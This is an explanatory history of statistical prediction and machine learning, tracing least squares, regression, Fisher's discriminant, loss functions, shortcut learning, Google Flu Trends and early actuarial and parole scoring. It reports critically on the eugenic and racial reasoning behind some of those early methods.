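# The statistical roots of machine learning and its early unintended outcomes

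## Prediction from past cases, and the ways it can go wrong

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from recorded examples instead of following hand-written rules. Most of its methods are forms of statistical prediction, which estimates an unknown outcome for a new case from past cases with known outcomes. Statistical prediction is much older than computers. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used birth and death records from Breslau to tabulate how many people of each age were alive there. From the table he could estimate the chance that a person of a given age would die within the year, and so price an annuity, which pays its owner a yearly sum for life. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, conclude from this example that prediction can work without physical laws, as long as new cases tend to follow the patterns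 of old ones.

Hardt and Recht also hold that machine learning today is surprisingly close to the pattern classification of the 1960s, with a few notable later additions. The same small vocabulary can therefore describe both a line fitted to measurements in 1805 and a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text.

### A borrower, two features and a formula

A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. It has files on past borrowers and takes two numbers from each, income and age. These are the features, the measured properties of a case that the method uses as input. Each file also records whether the borrower repaid. This outcome is the label, which the method is trained to reproduce. Here the label is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not. Together, the files are the training data.

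A simple formula multiplies each feature by a weight, an adjustable number that sets how much the feature counts, and adds up the results:

prediction = (w₁ × income) + (w₂ × age) + b

Income is in thousands, and b is a constant that shifts the total up or down. The bank treats any result above 0.5 as "will repay". Suppose the bank starts with w₁ = 0.02, w₂ = 0.01 and b = −0.7, and tries the formula on four invented borrowers. It then raises the income weight to 0.03 and tries again.

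| Borrower | Income | Age | Label | Prediction with w₁ = 0.02 | Prediction with w₁ = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 25 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| D | 25 | 35 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

With the lower weight, both people who repaid fall below the cut-off, so two of the four predictions are wrong. With the higher weight, all four are right.

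To find good weights without guesswork, the bank needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are and that training tries to make small. A common choice is the squared error, averaged over the n cases:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ (prediction − label)²

In the table it falls from 0.186 to 0.078. Training consists of many small changes like this one. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, gradient descent. The computer works out whether slightly changing each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts each weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

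The bank wants fewer wrong predictions, but training minimizes the average squared error because a count of mistakes changes only in jumps. If the income weight goes from 0.020 to 0.021, two predictions are still wrong, so the count doesn't reflect the improvement, but the average squared error drops from 0.186 to 0.168. Zhang and colleagues call a loss of this sort a surrogate objective. Even in this small example, what training minimizes differs from what the bank wants. In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (2020), the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek traces the use of a loss function in machine learning to the late 1950s, when researchers who wanted machines to recognize patterns such as printed letters borrowed it from statistical decision theory.

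### Cases kept out of training

A program can have a low loss on its training data and still fail on new cases. One that stored the four borrowers in a list and looked them up would have a loss of zero but could not make a prediction about a fifth. The bank wants generalization, which is accuracy on cases that were not in the training data. To measure it, a bank with 10,000 files might use 8,000 to set the weights and keep the other 2,000 for a held-out test.

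Suppose the formula gets 10% of those 2,000 test files wrong. The standard error of that figure is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the error rate on applicants of the same kind very probably lies between 8.7% and 11.3%. Four times as many test files would halve the standard error.

Whether a 10% error rate is good depends on the base rate, the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand examined 92,258 personal loans from a major British bank, of which 8.86% went bad. A rule that ignored every feature and predicted repayment for everyone would be wrong 8.86% of the time, beating a formula with a 10% error rate, but it would be useless because it would never turn down a bad loan. Most comparisons of methods treat all mistakes as equally serious, which Hand suspects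 is rarely appropriate.

The reasoning above depends heavily on the condition "of the same kind." A random split guarantees that the test files resemble the training files, but not that next year's applicants will. Hardt and Recht describe the resulting test as a demand for more of the same. Hand suspects that the assumption that future cases will match past ones is wrong more often than it is right.

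### Unintended outcomes, faults and misuse

An unintended outcome is a result that follows from the data, the loss or the reward as given, and that the makers did not want. (A reward is the number that a program which acts, such as a game player, receives for doing well, and that training tries to make large.)

Unintended outcomes differ from programming faults and deliberate misuse. If a line of code swaps the age and income columns, the predictions will be bad, and correcting the line will fix them. An unintended outcome has no faulty line to correct, and a second competent programmer who started from the same files and the same loss would get much the same result. Deliberate misuse requires someone who intends harm, such as an employee who uses a sound repayment formula to find people in financial difficulty and defraud them.

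*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes malicious use, which is intentional, from malfunction. It defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which covers both coding faults and unintended outcomes. The boundary between those two can blur. If a bank trains a model on files from the wrong year, the mistake is in the data and the code is sound. By the definition above, the result is an unintended outcome, though the bank's managers might well call it a blunder.

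### Four sources

Unintended outcomes commonly arise when a model learns a shortcut in the data, when its labels record earlier human decisions, when it is optimized for a proxy instead of the goal, or when the world differs from its training data. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) instead list six sources, including using a model for a job it was not built to do, and stress that several can affect one application at once. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, still uses several of their categories.

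A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right answer in the collected data but not in later use. For example, if a bank trained a formula on scans of old application forms, and the branch with the safest borrowers happened to print its forms on blue paper, the formula might give a high score to anyone who applied on blue paper. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small neural network, a program with layers of weights, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because its weights tracked position.

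At least three rules fit those training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also pass any held-out test from the same batch, so passing doesn't show which rule was learned. Only pictures in which shape no longer goes with position or pixel count can show that, and somebody has to suspect the link before making such pictures. A larger collection does not remove the problem by itself. Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

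Labels can be misleading in ways that testing on the same files won't reveal. Suppose a bank has no repayment records, so it trains a formula on its loan officers' approvals instead, and the formula turns down the same young applicants the officers used to turn down. It may still do very well on the held-out test, because the test labels come from the same officers. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the problem with two fictional colleagues. One, an engineer, finds that a smile detector too often misses women's smiles because it was trained on too few photographs of women, and improves it by adding many more. The other uses human ratings to predict the suitability of job candidates and finds that women score badly. Adding many more records of women changes nothing, because the new records come with the same sort of ratings.

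Human ratings are one kind of proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants, so these two sources overlap. But a proxy can also cause trouble when no human judgments are involved. Suppose a bank wants lasting profit but trains its model to predict whether borrowers will miss a payment in their first year. As a result, it loses customers who often pay a week late but always pay in full. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, meaning that the specified objective is an imperfect proxy for the one the developer intended.

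Even the definition of "default" can change. Hand writes that lenders commonly count a customer as defaulting after three months of arrears, but that four months might work better if the economy changed. A proxy's errors matter most when they differ between groups. According to Suresh and Guttag, purely random errors tend to average out as cases accumulate, but errors that differ between groups do not. They give the example of using arrests as a proxy for crime, where the same amount of crime produces more arrests in areas that police patrol more heavily.

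Even with accurate data and sound labels, a formula can fail when the people or conditions differ from those in the data. Suppose a bank fits its formula during years of steady employment and keeps using it after the town's main factory closes, when last year's income is a poor guide to next year's. Sometimes the way the data were collected creates the mismatch from the start. This is dataset bias, a systematic difference between the collected data and the cases the formula is used on. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so its files describe the people it accepted, but the bank uses its formula on everyone who applies. This problem is common enough in lending to have its own name, reject inference.

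In Hand's data on loans from 1993 to 1997, a rule fitted just before the start of the period made more mistakes as the years went by, because the customers changed while the rule's weights stayed the same. Lenders therefore update such rules every few months. Hand also compared a simple weighted sum with a more elaborate method, a tree of successive questions about the applicant, after fitting both on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for 24 months, the bank was already dealing with roughly the 40,000th customer by the time it could know how the first 5,000 loans had all ended. It could therefore start using the tree only when the tree's advantage was beginning to fade. A published *Comment* on the article, written from a credit-scoring perspective, agrees that such changes are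 a particular concern in that field, but replies that much of a practitioner's value lies in anticipating them and designing models that are relatively insensitive to them.

Acting on a formula's predictions can also change the patterns it relies on. Zhang and colleagues imagine a lender who discovers that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and applicants in sneakers tend to default, and who starts to lend accordingly. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, but nobody has become more likely to repay. The pattern in the old files was real, but it stopped holding because the lender acted on it.

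### Timeline

Most of the dates from 1943 to 2010 follow Hardt and Recht; the one for 1955 follows Mendon-Plasek.

| Year | Name |
| --- | --- |
| 1805 | Adrien-Marie Legendre: least squares |
| 1928 | Ernest Burgess: parole prediction table |
| 1936 | Ronald Fisher: linear discriminant analysis |
| 1943 | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts: artificial neuron |
| 1948 | Claude Shannon: *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* |
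| 1955 | Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen: pattern recognition |
| 1957 | Frank Rosenblatt: perceptron |
| 1959 | Arthur Samuel: checkers program |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams: back-propagation |
| 2010 | ImageNet challenge |
| 2017 | Ashish Vaswani and colleagues: transformer |
| 2026 | Bengio and colleagues: second *International AI Safety Report* |

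## Fitting a formula to measurements

Least squares, the oldest method in the timeline, came out of astronomy. To find the orbit of a comet, an astronomer measures its position in the sky on several nights. Each measurement gives an equation relating the unknown quantities that describe the orbit. An astronomer with as many equations as unknowns can solve them exactly, but there are usually more equations, and because every measurement is slightly off, no orbit satisfies them all. The error of an equation is the amount by which an orbit fails to satisfy it. In *On the Method of Least Squares* (1805), part of an appendix to a book on comets, the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre proposed choosing the orbit that makes the sum of the squared errors smallest.

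### Slope and intercept

The same method fits a straight line to points. Take three measurements, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), and the formula

prediction = w × x + b

Here w is the slope and b the intercept, the value of the line at x = 0. The three errors, prediction minus measurement, are w + b − 2, 2w + b − 3 and 3w + b − 5. Legendre gives a recipe for making the sum of their squares smallest. For each unknown, multiply every error by the number that stands before that unknown in it, add the products and set the total to zero. For b that number is always 1, and for w it is 1, 2 and 3 in turn:

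6w + 3b − 10 = 0

14w + 6b − 23 = 0

The solution is w = 1.5 and b = 0.33. Written for any number of points, with x̄ and ȳ for the averages of x and y, the recipe becomes

w = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

b = ȳ − w × x̄

At x = 4, the line predicts 6.33. The bank in the earlier example improved its weights in small steps, but with a formula this simple, anyone can directly compute the line that minimizes the sum of squares.

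Legendre conceded that any way of distributing the errors is somewhat arbitrary. He preferred least squares because it was general and easy to apply, and because he thought it kept extreme errors from having too much influence. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, his argument was purely algebraic and had no statistical content. The encyclopedia also describes two earlier proposals. One minimized the sum of the errors, ignoring their signs, under a side condition. The other, made by Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1786, minimized the largest error. For the three points above, the choice of method makes little difference. Minimizing the sum of the unsigned errors without the side condition gives an intercept of 0.5, and minimizing the largest error gives 0.25. The slope is 1.5 with every method, including least squares.

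Squaring the errors matters more when a measurement is badly wrong, because doubling an error quadruples its square. If a clerk writes the last point as (3, 15), the slope jumps from 1.5 to 6.5. Legendre advised discarding any equation whose error looks too large to be admissible and solving again with the rest. Here that would mean discarding the correct middle point, because the line has moved so far towards the false point that it misses it by only 1.8, while it misses the middle point by 3.7. With many more measurements a single mistake usually stands out, but one at the end of the range can still go unnoticed this way if it is extreme.

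Carl Friedrich Gauss gave least squares a basis in probability. In 1801 astronomers discovered and then lost the small planet Ceres, and Gauss computed its orbit from three observations, as an introduction to his *Theory of the Motion of the Heavenly Bodies* (1809) recounts. Three observations supply six angles, just enough to determine the six quantities that describe such an orbit, so the calculation did not itself require least squares. Legendre published the method first, but Gauss wrote in the 1809 book that he had used it since 1795, which began the priority dispute described in the biographical note *Carl Friedrich Gauss*.

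Gauss assumed that the average of several measurements of one quantity is its most probable value. From this he derived the bell-shaped normal curve, in which an error of size e has a probability proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. The probability of a set of independent errors is the product of their individual probabilities, so it is proportional to exp(−Σe²/2σ²) and is largest when the sum of the squared errors is smallest. Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, a history of the idea of error, calls the derivation circular. Legendre had already shown that the average is the least-squares answer for repeated measurements of one quantity, so Gauss assumed a special case of what he set out to justify. Laplace then supplied a better foundation by showing that sums of many small independent disturbances tend towards the normal curve.

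### Predicting far from the measurements

The line through the three points predicts 15.33 at x = 10, but this number deserves much less trust than the 6.33 at x = 4. If the last measurement had been 5.5 instead of 5, the prediction at x = 4 would rise by 0.67 and the one at x = 10 by 2.17. A small error in the slope grows with distance from the data. The usual formula for the standard error of the line at a given x is

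s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

where n is the number of points and s, here 0.41, estimates how far measurements scatter around the line. The result is 0.24 in the middle of the data, 0.62 at x = 4 and 2.32 at x = 10.

Even the last figure is too optimistic, because the calculation assumes a straight-line relationship. The curve 0.5x² − 0.5x + 2 passes through all three points, so its loss is zero. It predicts 8 at x = 4 and 47 at x = 10. More measurements between 1 and 3 might help show whether the line or the curve fits better in that range, but a formula that fits well there could still be wrong at 10.

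### Regression to the mean

In 1886 the English scientist Francis Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, used a straight line to predict people's heights. He had offered prizes for family records and so obtained the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to make it comparable with a man's, and averaged the two parents into a "mid-parent". The average height in the population was 68¼ inches. Galton's rule was that children deviate from this average by two-thirds as much as their mid-parent does:

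child's height = 68.25 + ⅔ × (mid-parent's height − 68.25)

Galton found the ratio by smoothing his table and drawing a line through the result. The last column below shows the rule applied to five of the groups in his table.

| Mid-parent's height (inches) | Number of children | Children's median height | Height by the two-thirds rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72.5 | 19 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 70.5 | 68 | 69.5 | 69.8 |
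| 68.5 | 219 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
| 66.5 | 78 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| 64.5 | 23 | 65.8 | 65.8 |

The fit is good except in the tallest group, which has only 19 children from six couples.

Galton explained the pattern by ancestry. He reasoned that a child inherits partly from more distant ancestors, whose average height is ordinary, and that this dilutes the parents' deviation. But the same table shows regression in the other direction. The mid-parent of a man of unusual height deviates, on average, only one-third as much as he does. Ancestry can't explain this, because a son's height doesn't affect his parents'. Regression appears whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated. The two ratios differ because averaging two parents' heights halves the variance. Swapping x and y in the slope formula above leaves the numerator unchanged but makes the denominator the children's variance, which is about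 twice as large, so ⅔ becomes ⅓.

Regression also does not make a population more uniform over time. Half of all men in Galton's data lay within 1.7 inches of the average, and half of the children of similar parents lay within 1.5 inches of their group's average. Brothers and sisters differ in height just enough to replace the variation that regression removes. Galton checked that the numbers balance: (⅔)² × 1.7²/2 + 1.5² comes to 2.89, which is 1.7².

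Anyone who selects extreme cases and measures them again can mistake regression toward the mean for the effect of something done in between. Suppose a bank sends the ten loan officers with the worst results to a training course and their results improve the next year. Part of their bad year was probably bad luck, so some improvement would have come without the course. The word "regression" has since lost its link to this phenomenon, and statisticians now use it for fitting almost any formula that predicts a number.

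### From a line to a classifier

Many predictions are about categories, such as which species a flower belongs to or whether a borrower will default. In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, Fisher (1936) showed how a weighted sum of measurements can separate two groups. He used data that the botanist Edgar Anderson had collected on 50 irises from each of three species, giving the length and width of their petals and sepals (the outer leaves of the flower). Two of the species are easy to separate by petal length alone. The petals of *Iris setosa* average 1.46 cm and those of *Iris versicolor* 4.26 cm, so a cut-off halfway between, at 2.86 cm, is a reasonable rule.

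To use all four measurements, Fisher looked for the weights λ in

X = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + λ₄x₄

that make the difference between the two species' averages of X as large as possible relative to the standard deviation of X within a species. A difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 separates two groups better than a difference of 3 with a standard deviation of 3. The rule then assigns a new flower to the species whose average X is nearer. As Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, notes, Fisher also connected this with regression. If one species gets the label 0 and the other the label 1, an ordinary least-squares fit gives the same weights up to a common scale. The bank's formula, with its labels of 0 and 1 and its cut-off, is a classifier of this type, and so are many of the credit scores that lenders later used.

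Besides sorting flowers, Fisher wanted to test a genetic hypothesis under which *versicolor* should lie two-thirds of the way from *setosa* to the third species, *Iris virginica*. For petal length, that would be 4.19 cm, close to the measured 4.26 cm. Two years later, *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (Fisher, 1938) presented the method as a general tool for any chosen classes, including the two sexes and plants with more or less desirable offspring.

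Mardia reports that a later extension of the method to three groups misclassifies only 2 of the 150 flowers. However, the weights were fitted to those same 150 flowers, so the figure does not measure how well the method classifies new ones. Another weakness is that the *setosa* and *versicolor* plants came from one natural colony and the *virginica* plants from another. Some of the measured difference between *virginica* and the others could therefore reflect where the plants grew, and a rule that relied on that part of the difference would be using a shortcut.

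### Eugenics and the early statisticians

Fisher's iris paper appeared in the *Annals of Eugenics*. Eugenics was a movement to change the inherited qualities of a population by influencing who had children. Galton, who coined the word in 1883, drew both his questions and his data from the study of heredity. He also experimented with sweet peas, but wrote that he cared about the seeds only for what they could show about human heredity. He applied his results to talent as well as height. He wrote that regression makes a parent unlikely to pass on any gift in full, though the children of a gifted couple are still much more likely to be gifted than those of a mediocre one.

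Karl Pearson developed much of the mathematics of correlation while working on heredity, and he held the Galton Chair of Eugenics at University College London. According to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (2026), Fisher succeeded him in 1933 and was a lifelong advocate of eugenics. For both men, eugenics was a professional field with a university chair and a journal, and they developed and published statistical methods within it.

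Fisher's support for eugenics is not in doubt, but historians and scientists still disagree about what he advocated. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (2021) acknowledges that he supported certain eugenic ideas from an early age, and notes that several institutions have removed his name from awards and buildings. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* (2025) contends that his 1930 book on genetics advocated neither white supremacy nor Nazism, and that critics have misread its chapters on civilization as being about race when they concern class. The discriminant formula gives the same weights for the irises whatever Fisher believed, but it does not show whether the classes are worth separating.

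### From error to loss

Legendre and Gauss treated an error as the difference between a measurement and the true value, such as a comet's actual position. In the 1830s and 1840s, the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet applied this idea to people. Because body measurements and crime counts followed curves like those of astronomical errors, he treated the average person as a real type, much like the true position of a star. According to Campolo, this made it possible to judge individuals by their distance from the average. Galton and Pearson, among others, helped end the belief in a single law of error by finding other distributions, and statisticians came to see differences between people as real variation rather than error.

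The word "loss" took on a statistical meaning in 1939, when the mathematician Abraham Wald pointed out that the importance of an error in industrial production can often be expressed in money. Wald's idea was part of the decision theory that pattern-recognition researchers borrowed from in the late 1950s, as Mendon-Plasek found. Campolo locates the decisive change in the work of Frank Rosenblatt, who built adjustable artificial neurons and defined error as the difference between the machine's response and the one its trainer wanted. The machine's weights then change to reduce that difference. Later, the statistician Vladimir Vapnik distinguished tasks by their loss. He defined predicting a number by squared error, and recognizing a category by a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

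Campolo's contrast is easy to overstate, because the arithmetic did not change. Legendre also subtracted recorded numbers from computed ones and minimized the sum of the squared differences. But the status of the recorded numbers did change. An astronomer knows that each observation is imperfect and uses many of them to estimate a position that exists independently of them. In machine learning, training usually treats the label as the correct answer, even when it may record a bad decision, as with the loan officers' approvals.

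### Google Flu Trends

A well-documented failure of a fitted formula concerns influenza. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of visits to doctors that are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. In 2008 Google began to estimate the same percentage from web searches with a delay of about a day. Its formula had a single feature:

logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + ε

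I is the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that are flu-related, α is the weight and ε is the error. The function logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) maps the range between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so the formula cannot predict a share below 0% or above 100%.

The hard part was deciding which searches to count in Q. Google's engineers took the 50 million most common queries in the United States and tested each against the CDC figures in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. They ranked the queries by fit and kept the best 45. The next 55 included queries about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. According to Google's paper, *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations", to the sum steeply reduced accuracy.

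With so many candidates and only 1,152 weekly data points, some queries were bound to match the flu figures by coincidence or because both rose and fell with the seasons. Google tested the formula on held-out data from 42 later weeks in each region, where the average correlation between its estimates and the CDC figures was 0.97, with 1 being perfect agreement. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a study from Google and the CDC, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) took this result as a sign that the formula had not overfit, which would have meant matching accidents of its training data. But the held-out weeks contained another ordinary winter flu season, so a query that only tracked winter could pass the test.

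In spring 2009 a new strain of influenza, H1N1, began to spread outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with the CDC's figures by adding up, week by week, the percentage points by which visits exceeded the level expected without an epidemic. The formula missed the first wave almost completely, giving a total of 0.3 when the observed total was 10.3.

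Cook and colleagues offer several explanations. Searches for complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, were a large part of the total in Q, and people made fewer of them during the pandemic. People may also use different words when they fall ill in summer. The CDC's percentage was itself a proxy that depended on how readily sick people saw a doctor, and there is some evidence that they did so more readily in the first weeks. Searches for "swine flu" were common, but the formula did not include them because they had not risen and fallen with flu in earlier years.

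In September 2009 Google replaced the formula with one that used about 160 queries, most of them more directly about flu. The new formula's correlation with the CDC figures for the first wave was 0.945, compared with 0.29 for the original. That comparison is biased towards the new formula, because its training data included the first wave. Its correlation of 0.985 in the second wave is better evidence of its accuracy, since most of those weeks came after the update.

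The new formula later made the opposite error and overestimated flu-like illness. At the peak of the 2012–13 season it put flu-like illness at 10.6% of visits, when the CDC's figure was 6.1%, and Olson and colleagues found that its estimate for the season's total excess was 2.7 times too high. The overestimates had begun before that season, and the formula's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

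Many observers blamed alarming news coverage, which makes healthy people search for flu. That could explain one winter of overestimates but hardly two years of them, and the formula had not made such errors during earlier flu scares. Critics also pointed to Google's changes to its search engine. From 2011 it suggested additional search terms, and from 2012 it listed possible diagnoses when someone typed symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Nobody outside the company could test this fully, because Google never published the complete list of queries.

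*Google Flu Trends Spatial Variability Validated Against Emergency Department Influenza-Related Visits* (2016) cites many studies that found close agreement between Google's estimates and recorded illness, and several forecasting models that successfully used the estimates as one input among others. The strongest evidence for combining the estimates with other data is a comparison of average errors. Google's estimates alone missed the CDC percentage by an average of 0.49 percentage points. A simple projection from the CDC's own older figures missed by 0.31, and a formula that combined the two and corrected for Google's recent errors missed by 0.23. The searches contained useful information, but estimates based on them alone were less accurate than a projection from the slow official statistics they were meant to anticipate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social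 media*, a review of new tools for tracking outbreaks.

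## Scoring people from tables of past cases

Fisher's iris rule and Google's flu formula used calculated weights, but an older way of predicting needs only sorting and counting. Someone divides past cases into groups, works out how often the outcome occurred in each group, and applies that rate to new members of the group. Halley did this for Breslau using only age. Insurers and prison officials later added other features, including race, nationality and character, and people argued more about the choice of groups than about the counting.

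### Race and life insurance

In 1881 the Prudential, an American life insurer, cut the benefits on Black customers' policies by a third while charging them the same premiums, citing their higher death rate. Massachusetts banned the practice in 1884 and other states followed, after which some companies stopped seeking Black customers. Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential, gave these companies a justification in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896). He collected death rates from censuses, army records and city health reports, and attributed the gap between Black and white Americans' death rates to inherited racial traits rather than living conditions. He predicted that Black Americans would gradually die out.

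Two rebuttals appeared in 1897. Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, argued that living conditions explained the death rates and that the 1890 census, on which Hoffman relied, was unsound. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois pointed out that recent death rates in several cities with white populations, including Naples, Budapest and Halley's own Breslau, were as high as those of Black Americans in cities. Hoffman had compared Black people with white people overall rather than with those in equally bad housing, so he could not separate the effects of race from those of poverty. The prediction of extinction soon failed, as the census count of Black Americans rose from about 7.5 million in 1890 to 8.8 million in 1900.

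The cause of a high death rate matters little to an insurer selling a one-year policy, since the deaths cost the company the same whatever the cause. It matters more for a life policy, which runs for decades, because housing and medicine can change a great deal in that time. Even an accurate average is a poor reason to turn away a healthy applicant when the company could ask about that applicant's own health.

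### Burgess's parole table

Parole releases a prisoner before the end of a sentence, under supervision and on conditions. In 1917 Illinois adopted sentences of no fixed length for most crimes, so parole officials largely decided how long a prisoner stayed in prison. By the mid-1920s the state had more than 7,000 prisoners, and Harcourt (2003) reports in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* that officials spent two or three minutes with each applicant they saw. In 1926, escaping prisoners killed a deputy warden. Police searched the warden's office and found letters about selling paroles for cash and favours, according to Stevenson and Cox (2026) in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. The state asked a group of academics, including the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, to study the parole system.

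Burgess took the records of 1,000 men paroled from each of three prisons, Pontiac, Menard and Joliet, counting back from the end of 1924. Every man had therefore been out for at least two and a half years. The label was whether officials had recorded a violation of parole. For each man Burgess also noted some two dozen items, which included:

- the offence, the number of accomplices, the plea and the sentence
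- previous criminal record, work record and punishments in prison
- age, marital status and whether the parents' home was broken
- the father's nationality, the type of neighbourhood and the "social type"
- whether the trial judge and prosecutor had recommended leniency
- mental age, personality type and a psychiatrist's prognosis

Burgess then divided each item into categories and worked out the parole violation rate in each. At Joliet the average was 28.4%. The rate was 44.4% for men with no work record, 30.3% for casual workers, 24.3% for irregular workers and 12.2% for regular workers.

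*Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) describes a rule that scored each man on 21 items. He got one point for each item on which his category had a violation rate below his prison's average, and none otherwise. At Joliet, regular and irregular workers each got a point for work record, although the irregular workers violated parole twice as often. Casual workers got none, although their violation rate was only six percentage points higher than that of irregular workers.

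Finally, Burgess grouped the men by total score and worked out a violation rate for each band. These are seven of the nine bands:

| Points | Men | Minor violations | Major violations | All violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 12 | 106 | 7.0% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 88 | 19.3% | 14.8% | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 15.0% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
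| 5–6 | 85 | 23.4% | 43.7% | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 12.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

This table covers only Joliet, although Harcourt describes Burgess as applying the test to all 3,000 men. Vold labels the table as Joliet's, its nine bands add up to 1,000 men, and their combined violation rate of 28.5% is almost exactly Joliet's average.

The table improves yes-or-no predictions only modestly, even though the violation rate rises steadily from 1.5% to 76% across its bands. Suppose the board had predicted a violation for every man with six points or fewer, the bands in which more than half the men violated parole. It would have flagged 110 men, of whom 76 violated parole and 34 did not, and missed the other 209 violators, for a total of 243 mistakes. Predicting success for every man would have made 285, so the table removes about 15% of the errors. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reports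 a similar average, 16%, for 22 published tables, and attributes it to the large number of men whose scores put them near the average risk. Counting errors this way understates the table's usefulness, since a board may well want to treat a 2% risk differently from a 44% risk even though success is the likelier outcome in both cases.

A more serious weakness is that Burgess used the same 1,000 men to decide which categories earned a point and to calculate the rates for the final scores. A category with few men could earn or lose its point by luck, which would make the table look more accurate than it was. Burgess did not test the table on other men to check for this.

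### Nationality, social type and neighbourhood

The social types show how unstable some categories were. Burgess sorted the men into types such as these, with the following violation rates:

| Social type | Joliet | Menard | Pontiac |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug addict | 83.3% | 66.7% | 4.3% |
| Hobo | 70.5% | 46.8% | 14.3% |
| Ne'er-do-well | 63.0% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Drunkard | 22.7% | 38.9% | 37.5% |
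| Farm boy | 16.7% | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| Recent immigrant | 4.0% | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| All men | 28.4% | 26.5% | 22.1% |

Under Burgess's rule, a drug addict would gain a point at Pontiac and lose one at Joliet. A recent immigrant would lose a point at Pontiac and gain one at Joliet. Only the farm boys did better than average in all three prisons.

Whoever read the file also had to choose the type. Vold objected that one man could easily be a hobo, a drunkard and a gangster at once, and that a second reader would probably not sort 1,000 cases the same way. Illinois officials later revised the list without making it much more exact. *Glueck Method of Parole Prediction Applied to 1,861 Cases of Burglars* (Hakeem, 1945) defines a "marginal" man as one who often turns to social agencies for help, and a "maladjusted" one as unstable, irresponsible and immature. Hakeem, a sociologist in the Illinois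 prisons, conceded that critics of the item had a point, but kept it because only one of the other 22 items was more closely related to the outcome. The item therefore helped to predict recorded violations, but this doesn't show that the men deserved the description. A parole officer who had read "ne'er-do-well" in a file might have watched the man more closely and so found more violations.

The score included the father's nationality, so a man could lose a point because of where his father came from. The sons of Irish, British and German fathers had the highest violation rates, and those of Italian, Polish and Lithuanian fathers the lowest. This was the opposite of the official prejudice of the time, since the US immigration law of 1924 had sharply restricted arrivals from southern and eastern Europe. Burgess counted 569 Black men in the sample, about 19% of the total, and according to Harcourt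 reported no violation rates by race. Race could still affect the score through the neighbourhood item. Stevenson and Cox cite a study of Burgess's private notes, which found that two of the nine neighbourhood categories were explicitly for Black areas.

The label also had problems. Burgess and Hakeem both defined a major violation as a new crime, while a minor one could be leaving the state or riding in a car without permission, or failing to send in a monthly report. Minor violations make up about two-fifths of the total in the Joliet table. Vold added that the records included only violations officials noticed, so some men listed as successes had probably broken the rules.

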